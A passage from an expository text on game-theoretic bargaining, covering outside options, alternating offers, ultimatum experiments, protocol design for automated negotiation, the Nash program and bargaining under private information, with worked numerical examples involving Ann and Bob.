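We can also reach the bounds by applying the two steps repeatedly. Bob can't get more than 100, so by step 1 Ann gets at least 20. By step 2 Bob then gets at most 82, so by step 1 Ann gets at least 34.40. These two minimums for Ann are her shares in the table for two and four turns. A deadline that gives Bob the last turn is the worst case for Ann, but it reduces her share only slightly if it is distant.

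### Somewhere else to go

Suppose that both discount factors are 0.9 and that Ann proposes first, so without the cousin she gets 52.63 and Bob gets 47.37. Now suppose that after refusing any offer, Bob may leave for good and collect 30 euros from the cousin. Economists call this an *outside option*.

If the cousin offers Bob 30, the agreement doesn't change. Bob can refuse Ann's offer, stay, and get 52.63 on his own turn, which is worth 47.37 to him now, so Ann can ignore a threat to leave for 30. If the cousin offers 60, the threat is credible, because the most Bob can get by staying is 64 on his next turn, which is worth only 57.60 now. Ann has to match the 60, and she keeps 40.

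So the option has no effect until it is worth more than the share Bob can bargain for, and then it sets his share. This conflicts with the cooperative model, in which the cousin's 30 euros entered the disagreement point and raised Bob's share from 50 to 65. Binmore and colleagues explain the difference by how Bob comes to get the money. If he has to choose to leave, the 30 euros are irrelevant. But suppose the parties don't mind waiting, and chance ends the talks after one refusal in ten, sending Bob to his cousin's. Then he is in effect sure of 30 euros and bargains with Ann over the other 70. Ann gets 70/1.9 = 36.84 and Bob gets 63.16, which is close to the cooperative answer. The term "reservation value" could describe the 30 euros in either situation, so a modeller also needs to specify which one Bob is in.

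Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested two ways of modelling a bargainer's outside option. The prediction that the option is irrelevant unless the bargainer would take it did well compared with the conventional method, which treats the option as the disagreement payoff.

Much depends on when a party may leave. If Ann can also walk out after *Bob* refuses, as a trader on the telephone can hang up, she can present an offer as final. Binmore and colleagues report that Shaked found several equilibria under this rule, some in which the other party believes the threat to leave and some in which it does not. Suppose Ann and Bob each have 5 euros waiting elsewhere. If they both expect every proposer to ask for 95 and hang up on a refusal, Ann should hang up when Bob refuses, because staying would get her only 5 euros on the next turn, which is worth 4.50 now,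 less than the 5 she can get by leaving. If they both expect nobody to hang up, she should stay, because the next turn will bring her 47.37.

In *Opting Out*, Sloof (2005) compared two rules about who can leave a negotiation in a laboratory experiment. Only the responder can leave in what Sloof called a bazaar, while the proposer can also leave in a high-tech market. Theory predicts that first proposers get much more in the high-tech market, and the results matched this prediction once Sloof allowed for a significant share of participants who disliked unequal outcomes.

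### Small changes with large effects

Rubinstein also considered a fixed cost of delay, whatever the amount at stake. Suppose every turn costs Ann 1 euro and Bob 2. When Ann proposes, she can keep 2 euros more than she would get on Bob's turn, because waiting for that turn costs him 2. When Bob proposes, he can offer her only 1 euro less than she would get on her turn, because waiting costs her 1. Each pair of turns therefore shifts the agreement another euro in Ann's favour, and this stops only when she takes all 100. If we swap the costs, she gets 1 euro and Bob gets 99, so a 1-euro difference in the cost of a turn decides who gets almost all the money.

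Although such a prediction shouldn't be taken literally for real people, it shows how much the answer depends on the form of the cost of delay, which a negotiator may know very little about. If both parties pay the same fixed cost, the two indifference equations become identical, and many divisions are subgame-perfect again. Binmore and colleagues add that if this cost is no more than a third of the total, some equilibria include refused offers before the agreement, so two rational people who know everything about each other can still waste money on delay.

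There can also be more than one equilibrium when money can only be divided into whole units. Suppose Ann and Bob divide the 100 euros in whole euros, with a discount factor of 0.995 each, and both plan to propose 60 for Ann and 40 for Bob on every turn and to refuse anything worse. If Ann asks for 61, Bob can have 39 now or 40 on the next turn. The 40 is worth 39.80 to him now, so his threat to refuse is credible. Waiting costs him at most half a euro, while the smallest possible concession is a whole euro. The same reasoning supports every other division. For a dollar divided into cents, Binmore and colleagues put the threshold for this result at a common discount factor of 0.99. With discount factors of 0.9 for Ann and 0.8 for Bob, using whole euros has little effect, and Ann's share can only be 70, 71 or 72.

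They do not think this spoils Rubinstein's result, because they believe people usually measure money more finely than their own patience. That seems right for two people bargaining over a large sum. It seems less safe for negotiating programs that exchange offers within milliseconds and choose from a short list of possible contracts, because a delay of one turn barely reduces the value of a deal, while the step from one contract to the next may be large. Those programs again face the many equilibria that de Jonge's theorem describes.

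Adding a third player can also make the equilibrium non-unique. In an example of Shaked's, three players take turns proposing how to share a cake, and a proposal needs everyone's consent. If their common discount factor is at least one half, any division can result from a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Suppose the players expect to get a third each, and Carol asks for more. Everyone then expects that a player she offered less than half, say Bob, will get the whole cake on the next turn. The whole cake a turn later is worth at least half of it now, so Bob refuses, and Carol gains nothing by asking for more.

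Other additions to the protocol also change the outcome:

- Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, let both parties commit themselves to some share, visibly and at the same time, before each round. The commitment lasts for that round and has a small cost, which rises with the share. As the cost approaches zero and the number of rounds grows, the shares in Rubinstein's solution change places. With a common discount factor of 0.9, Ann would get 47.37 for speaking first and Bob 52.63.
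- Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, have the parties play another game in every period without agreement, as the two ice-cream sellers would if they had to go on deciding whether to advertise while they discussed their contract. The model can then have several perfect equilibria.

### Offers that nobody may repeat

Rubinstein's solution needs discount factors, which are hard to measure. A protocol can also have a subgame-perfect equilibrium with a definite result when the parties only rank the possible agreements and do not mind waiting. In *Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences*, Hazon, Erlich and colleagues (2024) study such a protocol, which Nejat Anbarci had proposed earlier. Two parties who know each other's rankings take turns offering an item from a finite list, and neither may offer an item that has already been refused. If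 they refuse everything else, the last item becomes the agreement, since both prefer any item to none.

Suppose Ann and Bob have to choose one of six restaurants, which we can call A to F, and Ann makes the first offer.

| | Best | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann's ranking** | F | E | D | C | B | A |
| **Bob's ranking** | A | C | B | F | D | E |

Ann makes the offers on turns 1, 3 and 5, so Bob can refuse three restaurants. Ann can refuse only two, on turns 2 and 4, because a single restaurant remains on turn 6. Bob can rule out his three worst, F, D and E, and Ann can rule out her two worst, B and A, so two rational players must end up with C.

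The equilibrium strategies lead to C indirectly. On each turn, a party offers a restaurant that is in the lower part of both rankings, if there is one, and otherwise the restaurant that the other party likes least. The other party works out what the outcome will be if it refuses, and accepts only an offer that is at least as good. Ann offers E and Bob refuses, then Bob offers A and Ann refuses. The offers of D, B and F are also refused, and then Bob offers C, which Ann accepts. Each refused offer uses up one of the other party's refusals. Ann could get the same result by offering C at once, but she would gain nothing by offering her favourite, F, because Bob would refuse it.

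The party that makes the second offer has the advantage here, whereas in Rubinstein's model the first does. If Bob makes the first offer, Ann has three refusals and he has two. She can rule out C, B and A, he can rule out D and E, and they end at F, her favourite. With an even number of items, the party that goes second has one more refusal, and in this example that moves the outcome three places up Ann's ranking compared with when she goes first.

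Anbarci had already shown that the equilibrium result is unique. Hazon and colleagues prove that their strategies lead to this result and that it is Pareto-optimal. A player can compute the next move in time proportional to the number of items. The rule against repeating an offer pushes the players to agree, as impatience does in Rubinstein's model, because every refusal shortens the list of items that can still be offered.

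### What people do with an ultimatum

All of these results are predictions about players who pursue their own utility and can reason backwards, so experiments are needed to test whether people behave this way. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment that keeps the money fixed and changes only the procedure. In it, 288 students in Jena divided 12 euros in pairs. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. Each student kept the same role for 16 rounds and met a new partner in every round.

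Ninety-six students played under each of three sets of rules. In the ultimatum game, the proposer made an offer and the responder, without seeing it, stated the lowest offer he or she would accept. In the second version, the responder set a binding minimum that the proposer saw before making an offer. In the third, both players committed to limits at the same time, and the proposer then made an offer within them.

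If players care only about their own money, backward induction gives the proposer all 12 euros in the ultimatum game. When only the responder can commit, she should demand 10 and leave the proposer the 2 euros he would get anyway. Chlaß and Miettinen predict the same 2–10 split when both can commit, although that game has other equilibria. Making the responder's minimum binding and visible should therefore be enough to move 10 of the 12 euros to her.

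The students moved in that direction but not nearly as far. Responders who could commit set a minimum of 6.4 euros on average, well above the minimums in the ultimatum game. The most common choice was 6, an equal split, and none of the roughly 1,500 commitments was for 10. In the ultimatum game, proposers claimed the larger share, and responders often refused small offers, which cost both sides money. Chlaß and Miettinen note that this is typical of ultimatum experiments, in which proposers offer 40–50% on average and responders are very likely to refuse 20% or less.

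Inexperience does not explain the gap well. A responder who commits first has incentives that mirror those of a proposer in the ultimatum game, yet the proposers demanded much more, and the difference grew over the 16 rounds. If the students had been learning to play the equilibrium, the two groups' demands should have converged. In the late rounds, almost no money was wasted under either commitment rule, while the ultimatum game still produced costly refusals. No equilibrium based on money alone predicts this result.

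The theory can be defended by assuming that the students cared about more than money. Someone who refuses 2 euros out of 12 may prefer getting nothing to accepting an insulting offer. If Ann knows that Bob feels this way about any share below 30 out of 100, her subgame-perfect offer is 30, and the equilibrium analysis still holds. She would also be unwise to ask a stranger for 99 euros, since the stranger may feel the same way. Chlaß and Miettinen find that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities fit their data best. Either would make a player's utility depend on how the other person used the rules as well as on who got what. This defence is legitimate, but it means that theorists can no longer infer a player's utility from the money alone, and a model flexible enough to explain any refusal after the fact predicts little.

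### Choosing the rules

If the procedure shapes the result, whoever controls the procedure can use it to get the results they want. Zlotkin and Rosenschein apply this idea to negotiation between machines in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*. They ask how to design the rules of an interaction, whereas other researchers had used game theory to ask how to program a computer for a given interaction. They think game theory suits computers particularly well, because the idea of a strategy fixed before the game starts describes programs fairly well and people poorly.

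They list five properties that a designer might want:

- *Efficiency*: the agreements should be Pareto-optimal.
- *Stability*: no designer should gain by replacing the recommended strategy with a manipulative one.
- *Simplicity*: the agents should need little computation and communication.
- *Distribution*: the protocol should not depend on a central decision maker.
- *Symmetry*: the agents should not have to play different roles.

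The ultimatum game needs only one message and one answer, no central authority, and very little calculation. Its equilibrium wastes nothing if the players care only about money, but it treats them very unequally. Alternating offers treat the players more equally but require more calculation. The Nash demand game, in which players submit sealed claims, is perfectly symmetric, but they may end up with nothing.

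A small change to the ultimatum game can fix its main fault. Let Ann split the 100 euros into two piles, and let Bob choose which pile to take. He will take the larger one, so Ann does best to make them equal, and each gets 50 euros even if both are entirely selfish. The outcome can favour Ann, though, if the piles contain different goods instead of money and she knows Bob's tastes. She can then make one pile that he only just prefers and keep the other, which she likes much better.

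Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that the five properties can conflict, as efficiency and stability sometimes do. They regard stability as especially important in open systems, where new programs by unknown designers keep arriving. If the recommended strategy is the best one for each individual, a newcomer's designer has no reason to choose a different one. This holds only if the protocol's designer has correctly worked out what the parties want, how much they lose from delay, and the resulting equilibrium.

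It also takes someone who can impose the rules, such as a marketplace operator. Ann and Bob could not simply agree on a protocol beforehand, because each would want to make the single offer, so their disagreement about the money would become a disagreement about the rules.

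## When the two approaches give the same answer

A cooperative solution does not depend on the protocol, but under some protocols the equilibrium of the negotiation game is at or very near the agreement that the solution picks. The *Nash program* is the search for such protocols. If the negotiation game is plausible, the match supports the cooperative solution, because two quite different sets of assumptions lead to the same agreement.

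Nash began the program in 1953, when his axioms and his model of the negotiation led to the same agreement. In a passage that Serrano quotes, Nash called it "rather significant that this different approach yields the same solution" and took this as a sign that the solution suits more situations than his negotiation model describes.

### Nash's smoothing argument

Nash modelled negotiation as a demand game, in which a claim becomes worthless as soon as it exceeds what the other party's claim leaves. He replaced this sudden drop in value with a gradual one, found the equilibrium, and then made the drop steeper and steeper.

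Suppose Ann and Bob are unsure how much money there is. The most likely sum is 100 euros. Other sums are less likely the further they are from 100, and sums below 99 or above 101 are impossible. Ann claims *x* and Bob claims *y*, which need not be whole numbers of euros. If the money covers both claims, each gets what they claimed, and otherwise they get nothing. Let *P* be the probability that both claims are covered. Ann's expected utility is then *xP*.

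1. If Ann raises her claim slightly, she gains the fraction 1/*x* for each extra euro, but *P* falls by some fraction *h* for each extra euro. She is content with her claim only when 1/*x* = *h*.
2. Bob is content only when 1/*y* = *h*. The fraction *h* depends on the sum of the claims, so it is the same for both of them.
3. In any equilibrium with some chance of agreement, *x* must therefore equal *y*.
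4. As long as the claims add up to 99 or less, *h* is zero and both people want more. They stop just above that sum, at about 49.51 euros each.

If the sum can only lie between 99.90 and 100.10, they claim 49.95 each, and as the uncertainty disappears their claims approach 50. A division of 60 and 40 is no longer an equilibrium. If *h* is 2% per euro, for example, an extra euro adds 1.7% to Ann's claim and 2.5% to Bob's, so Ann does better by asking for less and Bob by asking for more.

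With other utility functions, the condition becomes *u*₁′(*x*)/*u*₁(*x*) = *h* = *u*₂′(*y*)/*u*₂(*y*). When *x* and *y* add up to almost exactly 100, this is also the condition for maximising the product of utilities. If Bob's utility is the square root of his euros, the condition is 1/*x* = 1/(2*y*), so Ann gets close to 66.67 euros, the amount the Nash bargaining solution gives her.

The argument does not rule out one kind of equilibrium, in which each player claims more than 101 euros. There is then no chance of agreement, and neither player can create one alone. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein therefore state the result only for equilibria that lead to agreement with positive probability. They also require the probability of agreement to change smoothly, and the result can fail without this condition. Suppose every sum between 99 and 101 euros is equally likely. Claims that add up to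 99 are still certain to succeed, but the first cent above that lowers the chance of success by half a percentage point. Any two claims of at least 2 euros that add up to 99 are then an equilibrium, so there are many equilibria again.

Luce and Raiffa accepted Nash's mathematics in the 1950s but wrote that "we fail to see why it is relevant". Their complaint has some merit, since the original game contains no uncertainty. One reply is that real negotiators rarely know exactly what the other side can afford, and that an equilibrium that disappears when players are slightly uncertain is a poor forecast.

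In a newer criticism, *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, Duman and Trockel (2020) let the uncertainty affect the two parties unequally. For one pair of claims in one of their perturbed games, Ann has a 93% chance of collecting hers and Bob has only an 84% chance of collecting his. As this uncertainty shrinks, the equilibrium approaches 70 euros for Ann and 30 for Bob. Other degrees of inequality can lead to any other division that gives both of them something, and Duman and Trockel conclude that the even split is no more stable than the rest. Nash's result holds if the two claims are always met or refused together and both people judge the odds alike, because their chances are then equal. This assumes symmetry, which Nash's other derivation states explicitly as an axiom.

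In *Equilibrium and Infeasibility*, Reulke, Touati and El-Azouzi (2026) apply a similar method to games in which some players' choices can leave another with no permitted move. They replace each player's limits with a penalty for exceeding them, find the equilibrium, and raise the penalty without bound. They relate the resulting solution to Nash's and note that it depends on which penalty function the theorist chooses.

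### Offers in quick succession

Rubinstein's game of alternating offers also leads to this product. Let the discount factors again be 0.9 for Ann and 0.8 for Bob, with each turn taking a day. Now suppose the rules change to allow two offers a day, or ten, or a hundred. Ann and Bob are as patient as before, so with ten offers a day their discount factors per turn are 0.9^0.1 = 0.990 and 0.8^0.1 = 0.978.

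| Offers per day | Ann's share if she starts | Ann's share if Bob starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.43 | 64.29 |
| 2 | 69.70 | 66.12 |
| 10 | 68.28 | 67.57 |
| 100 | 67.96 | 67.89 |

Both columns approach 67.93. To find this limit, write the discount factors for a turn of length τ as e^(−ρ_A τ) and e^(−ρ_B τ), where ρ_A = −ln 0.9 = 0.1054 and ρ_B = −ln 0.8 = 0.2231. When τ is small, 1 − e^(−ρτ) is almost exactly ρτ, so Ann's share becomes

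100(1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A δ_B) → 100ρ_B / (ρ_A + ρ_B) = 100 × 0.2231 / 0.3285 = 67.9.

This is the weighted Nash solution in which Ann's bargaining power *p* is 0.679.

The product appears because a responder has to be indifferent between accepting and waiting. Let both parties have the same discount factor δ, and let Ann's share be *a* when she proposes and *b* when Bob does. Then *u*₁(*b*) = δ*u*₁(*a*) and *u*₂(100 − *a*) = δ*u*₂(100 − *b*). Multiplying the first equation by *u*₂(100 − *b*) and the second by *u*₁(*a*) gives

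*u*₁(*b*) × *u*₂(100 − *b*) = *u*₁(*a*) × *u*₂(100 − *a*).

So the two proposals have the same product of utilities, and Serrano stresses that this holds for every value of δ. They lie on either side of the agreement with the largest product and approach it as δ approaches 1. If Bob's utility is the square root of his euros and δ is 0.9, Ann's share is 70.11 when she proposes and 63.10 when Bob does, and both proposals have a product of 383.3. With δ at 0.99, the shares are 67.00 and 66.33, on either side of the Nash solution of 66.67.

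Short intervals also address the objection, considered by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, that someone who has just refused an offer has no reason to wait a fixed period before making a counteroffer. When the periods are very short, the model no longer relies on a rigid timetable. The limit does require finely divisible money, because if the parties can only divide whole euros, there are many equilibria again when they make a hundred offers a day.

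### Impatience, breakdown and the disagreement point

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared two versions of alternating offers. In one, the parties settle because they are impatient, and in the other because each refusal risks ending the talks. As either pressure becomes negligible, the equilibrium approaches a Nash bargaining solution, but the utilities in the Nash product express the parties' time preferences in the first version and their attitudes to risk in the second.

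The split can depend heavily on whether the pressure to agree comes from impatience or from the risk of breakdown. Suppose that Bob is risk-averse, with the square root as his utility for lotteries, but that he and Ann both value a euro on the next turn at 99 cents now. If impatience is the only pressure, nobody faces a gamble, and Ann gets 50.25 euros as the first proposer. If they don't mind waiting, but each refusal carries a 1% risk that the money disappears, every refusal is a gamble, and Ann gets 67.00 euros. An economist who measured Bob's utility function from his choices between lotteries and put it into Nash's formula would be right about the second negotiation but badly wrong about the first.

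The source of the pressure also determines the disagreement point. Suppose each worker in a wage dispute brings the firm 200 euros a day. During a strike, each worker gets 40 euros a day from the union and the firm gets nothing. The workers could also leave for other jobs that pay 100 euros a day. Both sides are equally patient and indifferent to risk. What a worker gets without an agreement could mean either the strike pay or the pay in another job. Nash's formula gives a daily wage of 120 euros if it means the strike pay and 150 euros if it means the pay in another job.

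In the alternating-offers model, as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein explain, the right figure is what the parties would get if they went on refusing each other's offers for ever:

- If the strike simply continues until somebody gives in, the figure is 40 and the wage is 120. The other jobs are an outside option, so they make no difference unless they pay more than 120.
- If the main danger is that the plant closes for good during the dispute, forcing the workers into those other jobs, the figure is 100 and the wage is 150.
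- If both pressures matter, the figure is an average of the two. When the rate at which closure threatens equals the rate at which the parties discount the future, it is 70, and the wage is 135.

In the first case, every extra euro of daily strike pay raises the wage by 50 cents, but in the second it has no effect. The formula is the same in both, and we can tell which numbers to use only from the model of the process.

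In *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents*, the union decides in each period whether to strike, rather than striking automatically when there is no agreement. Some subgame-perfect equilibria include several periods of strikes before an agreement, even though both sides are rational and fully informed. The disagreement payoff in this game depends on the equilibrium as well as on the rules.

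Nash let the parties choose what would happen without an agreement. In his *threat game*, they first bind themselves to threats and then play the smoothed demand game. The two ice-cream sellers, for example, would each announce whether they would advertise if they failed to sign a contract. If both threaten to advertise, the disagreement point is 40 each, and the contract gives them 50 each. If Ann threatens to advertise and Bob doesn't, the disagreement point is 70 for her and 20 for him. No contract could then make one better off without making the other worse off, so Bob gets only 20. Both therefore threaten to advertise. Nash showed that all equilibria of such a game yield the same agreement, as long as an umpire holds the players to their threats.

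### Procedures that lead to other solutions

The Nash program has grown beyond Nash's own solution. Serrano (2020), in *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program*, counted 69 papers from 2006 to 2020. Some of these papers, and some older ones, show that other procedures lead to solutions that rival Nash's.

Hervé Moulin found a game in 1984 that leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Ann and Bob each bid a probability, and the higher bidder proposes a division. If the other player refuses, that player gets to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer with the probability that won the auction. Otherwise both get nothing. When Bob's utility is the square root of his euros, both bid 0.618. If Ann wins, Bob can refuse and have a 61.8% chance of taking all 100 euros, which gives him an expected utility of 6.18. She therefore has to offer him 38.20 euros and keeps 61.80. If Bob wins, the same chance is worth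 61.80 euros to Ann, so he has to offer her that much and the division is the same.

Serrano contrasts Moulin's game with the procedures that lead to Nash's solution. In those procedures, the proposals stay close to the final agreement, so only small changes around it matter. In Moulin's game, each party can threaten to take everything, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution likewise depends on the most that each could get. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein doubt whether auctioning "fractions of a dictatorship" counts as bargaining in the ordinary sense, and it is hard to think of a negotiation that works this way.

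Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, starts from Schelling's idea that bargainers try to convince each other that they cannot retreat. Both parties announce demands. If these are incompatible, each decides whether to stick to its demand or accept the other's offer, and backing down carries a penalty that rises with the amount conceded. If both stick, they try again in the next period. Dutta concentrates on equilibria that the parties would not jointly want to renegotiate, and in these they agree at once. As the penalty becomes extremely large, the only division that remains is the *Kalai solution*, which gives the parties gains in a fixed proportion and includes the egalitarian rule as a special case.

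In the simplest version, where utility equals euros, the ratio of Ann's share to Bob's tends to

[*k*_A / (1 − δ_A)] / [*k*_B / (1 − δ_B)],

where *k*_A and *k*_B are the costs of backing down per euro conceded. If Ann and Bob are equally patient and backing down costs Ann twice as much, she gets 66.67 euros, because her demand is the more credible one. The model also supplies the exchange rate between the parties' units of utility that the egalitarian rule lacks, because the costs of backing down and the discount factors fix it. Hu and Rocheteau reached the Kalai solution in 2020 by another route, which Dutta describes. They cut the money into many slices and had the parties bargain over one slice at a time in Rubinstein's manner.

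#### Three or more parties

With three or more parties, work in the program has concentrated on the core and on the *Shapley value*, which gives each player the average amount that player adds by joining those already present, when every order of arrival is equally likely. In an example from Serrano's earlier survey, Ann and either Bob or Carol can earn 54 euros together, and all three can earn 60. No other group earns anything. Ann adds 0 if she arrives first, 54 if second and 60 if last, so her Shapley value is 38. Bob and Carol get 11 each.

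Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell devised a game in 1996 that leads to these numbers. Chance picks a proposer, and if anybody refuses the proposal, the proposer may have to leave. In the version where the proposer always leaves after a refusal, Ann can keep all 60 when she proposes, since Bob and Carol earn nothing without her. If Bob proposes, a refusal would leave Ann and Carol to share 54, so he has to offer them 27 each and keeps 6. Carol likewise keeps 6 when she proposes. On average, Ann gets (60 + 27 + 27)/3 = 38 and the other two get 11 each.

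The Shapley value is outside the core here, because Ann and Bob get 49 between them and could earn 54 by themselves. Serrano reports that in the games that lead to the core, a leader assembles a coalition by making proposals. These games reach the whole core only if they also offset the leader's advantage, for instance by choosing the proposer at random. In Serrano's own game, Ann always proposes, and anyone who refuses renegotiates with her alone under a fixed rule. She gets 54 and the others 3 each, a point in the core called the *nucleolus*. Ann therefore gains 16 euros from changes in the chance of being the proposer and in what happens to a proposer after a refusal.

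Cooperative axioms have also influenced the design of non-cooperative games. In 1996, Krishna and Serrano got rid of the many equilibria of three-player alternating offers by letting anyone who accepts a share take it and leave. They took the idea from the cooperative axiom that a solution should still apply to the remaining players when others leave with their shares.

More recent work extends both approaches. Ray and Vohra (2025) extend the Nash bargaining solution to negotiations in which whole coalitions, as well as individuals, can walk away. In *Decentralized multilateral bargaining*, Ju and Vidal-Puga generalise alternating offers to many players who can make partial agreements, and reach a solution that combines Nash's with the Shapley value.

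### The dispute over details

This variety of results is also the main complaint against the program. Polanski and Vega-Redondo, in *Coalition bargaining in repeated games*, observe that models of coalition bargaining lead to the Shapley value, the nucleolus or a point in the core, depending on the procedure the theorist assumes. Rogna warns in a review that even minor differences between protocols can change the result significantly. An outside observer may know that three firms negotiated for a month, but rarely knows which firm would have had to leave after a refusal.

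Polanski and Vega-Redondo therefore leave out the protocol. They require that a coalition forms if and only if each member gets at least the share it can expect from the future, that the members divide everything they earn, and that they split equally whatever exceeds their expectations. These conditions need far less information than a game tree. However, the equal split, like Nash's symmetry axiom, is an assumption about bargaining power, and unequal weights would change the members' shares. These weights stand in for the omitted details of the protocol, and nobody observes them either.

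Another complaint is that it is too easy to build a game whose equilibrium matches a given solution. Serrano describes a trivial game that works for any solution. The players get the payoffs that the solution recommends if they all agree to them, and something bad otherwise. Suppose a theorist wants to defend 90 euros for Ann and 10 for Bob. In this game, Ann and Bob each say whether they accept this division, and they get nothing unless both say yes. Both saying yes is an equilibrium, but it gives the division no support, because the theorist wrote the division into the rules.

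Serrano's remedy is to prefer rules that don't depend on the players' preferences, so that the same rules lead to the right agreement whatever those preferences are. Alternating offers meet this standard. The rules include neither the square root nor the number 66.67, yet Ann gets close to 66.67 when Bob is risk-averse and about 50 when he is not. Serrano is still reluctant to call such a game the "foundation" of a cooperative solution, because the word suggests a robustness that game trees often lack, and he thinks it suits the axioms better.

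Defenders of the program can accept most of this. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, who find cooperative theory "too general" and non-cooperative theory "too special", think the program's ultimate aim is to classify the institutions in which people negotiate and find a suitable solution for each class. On this view, different procedures can lead to different solutions without undermining the program, because economists use the procedure to decide which solution to apply. The wage dispute supports them, since the axioms fit a wage of 120 as well as one of 150. Their case is weaker for the coalition games, where the solution depends on details that rarely correspond to anything in a real institution, such as whether a rejected proposer has to leave.

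A negotiator can rely on the match between the two approaches to the extent that the actual rules resemble the game behind it. An economist who knows only that a union and a firm exchanged offers for weeks can reasonably use the formula. But Ann's 67.9 euros come from a negotiation with rapid offers and no foreseeable deadline. If the discount factors are the same but there are only four turns and Bob has the last one, she can expect about half as much, and she needs to solve that game instead of using the formula.

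## What each side knows about the other's preferences

To solve that game, Ann must know Bob's discount factor as well as her own, and people seldom tell an opponent how eager they are to settle. The examples so far have mostly avoided this problem by assuming that Ann and Bob know each other's utility functions.

Most cooperative models assume that each side knows the other's preferences. Researchers who build negotiating programs usually assume instead that a program knows its own user's utility function and little or nothing about its opponent's. Neither cooperative nor non-cooperative game theory is defined by how much the parties know. Gerding, van Bragt and La Poutré (2000), in *Scientific Approaches and Techniques for Negotiation*, list complete knowledge among the simplifying assumptions that game theorists make to keep the mathematics manageable.

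Both cooperative and non-cooperative theorists have dropped the assumption that each side knows the other's preferences. In 1972 Harsanyi and Selten extended Nash's axioms to parties with private information, and in 1984 Roger Myerson proposed another cooperative solution for such parties. In non-cooperative theory, Rubinstein's players know each other's preferences, but the buyer and seller in Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson's *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983) do not.

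| | Parties know each other's preferences | Preferences are private |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | Nash (1950) | Harsanyi and Selten (1972), Myerson (1984) |
| **Non-cooperative** | Rubinstein (1982) | Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) |

Ann needs the bottom row to compare plans, because only that row contains them. Her column depends on what she knows about Bob.

### Types

Game theorists call information *imperfect* when a player moves without knowing some earlier or simultaneous move. The sealed envelopes are an example, since Ann knows Bob's utility function but not his claim. Information is *incomplete* when a player doesn't know a feature of the game itself. Suppose Ann makes Bob a single offer from the 100 euros without being sure whether he has the cousin with the 30 euros. She will see every move, but she doesn't know Bob's reservation value. Without it she can't fill in his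 utilities at the end of the game, so she can't work out his best reply.

In the late 1960s Harsanyi found a way to turn incomplete information into imperfect information. Nature moves first and chooses Bob's *type*, which is either "cousin" or "no cousin". Bob sees the choice, but Ann knows only the probabilities. The game now includes the utilities of both types, and Ann lacks only knowledge of an earlier move, which the existing theory can handle. Bob's strategy becomes a rule that gives a plan for each type. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, every type of every party does as well as it can on average, given the other parties' rules.

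Suppose there is a 20% chance that Bob has a cousin. In whole euros, Bob accepts 31 or more if he has a cousin and 1 or more if he doesn't. If Ann offers 31, she always keeps 69. If she offers 1, she has an 80% chance of keeping 99, which averages 79.20, so she offers 1. The talks then fail 20% of the time, although a deal would have given the two of them 70 euros more in total than the cousin would pay. Offering 31 is better for Ann only if the probability of a cousin is above about 30%.

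Private information interests economists who study strikes and broken-off talks because it can cause them even when nobody makes a mistake, as in this case. If Bob had a cousin, he would gladly tell Ann about him. But he would tell her the same story if he had no cousin, so she learns nothing from it.

Harsanyi's device requires the probabilities to be *common knowledge*, as Gerding and colleagues explain. Ann and Bob must both know the 20%, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end, so it can't just be Ann's private guess. Ann's beliefs don't affect Bob's reply to a final offer, but they would if there were a second round. A Bob without a cousin might then refuse 1 euro in the hope that Ann will think he has a cousin, and whether this is a good gamble depends on what he thinks she believes. The modeller can add types for different beliefs, but the probabilities of these new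 types must again be common knowledge. That is plausible for two car dealers who have read the same price guide, and much less so for strangers or for two programs by different designers.

Private information also changes the cooperative branch. Suppose an arbitrator wants to give Ann and Bob equal gains, which means 50 euros each if Bob has no cousin, and 35 for Ann and 65 for Bob if he does. If the arbitrator simply asks, Bob will always say that he has a cousin. The arbitrator could instead declare that if Bob says this, he gets 65 with probability 10/13, and otherwise there is no agreement. Without a cousin, Bob then gets 50 on average whatever he says, so he has no reason to lie. With a cousin, he gets 56.92 on average by telling the truth and 50 by denying it. However, when there is a cousin, the arbitrator deliberately wastes the money 23% of the time.

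When the parties are unsure of each other's preferences, a cooperative solution has to choose among whole arrangements, not just divisions. Harsanyi and Selten used a longer version of Nash's product, with a factor for each type of each party, raised to the power of that type's probability. Myerson chose among arrangements under which no type gains by lying. That condition comes from non-cooperative theory, since it concerns what each party would do for its own benefit.

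### Sealed bids for a bicycle

Ann now owns a bicycle that Bob would like to buy. It is worth *s* to her and *v* to him. Each knows only their own value and regards the other's as equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 euros. We count money in hundreds of euros, so both values lie between 0 and 1.

In the game that Chatterjee and Samuelson studied, Ann writes down an asking price *a* and Bob writes down a bid *b*, and neither sees the other's figure. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, Bob buys the bicycle at the price halfway between them. Otherwise Ann keeps it.

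Honesty is not an equilibrium. If Bob always bid his true value and Ann's value were 30 euros, she would do best to ask for 53.33. To find an equilibrium, suppose that Bob's bid rises in a straight line with his value, up to some highest bid *B*. If Ann raises her asking price by a tiny amount, she gets half of that amount extra in every sale she still makes, and those sales come from bids between *a* and *B*. She also loses the sales to bidders who were only just above *a*, each worth *a* − *s* to her. Bob's bids are evenly spread, so the gain and the loss balance when

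(*B* − *a*)/2 = *a* − *s*, which gives *a* = 2*s*/3 + *B*/3.

The same reasoning for Bob gives *b* = 2*v*/3 + *A*/3, where *A* is Ann's lowest asking price. She asks for it when *s* = 0, so *A* = *B*/3. Bob makes his highest bid when *v* = 1, so *B* = 2/3 + *A*/3. Solving these gives *B* = 3/4 and *A* = 1/4, and the strategies are

*a* = 2*s*/3 + 1/4 and *b* = 2*v*/3 + 1/12.

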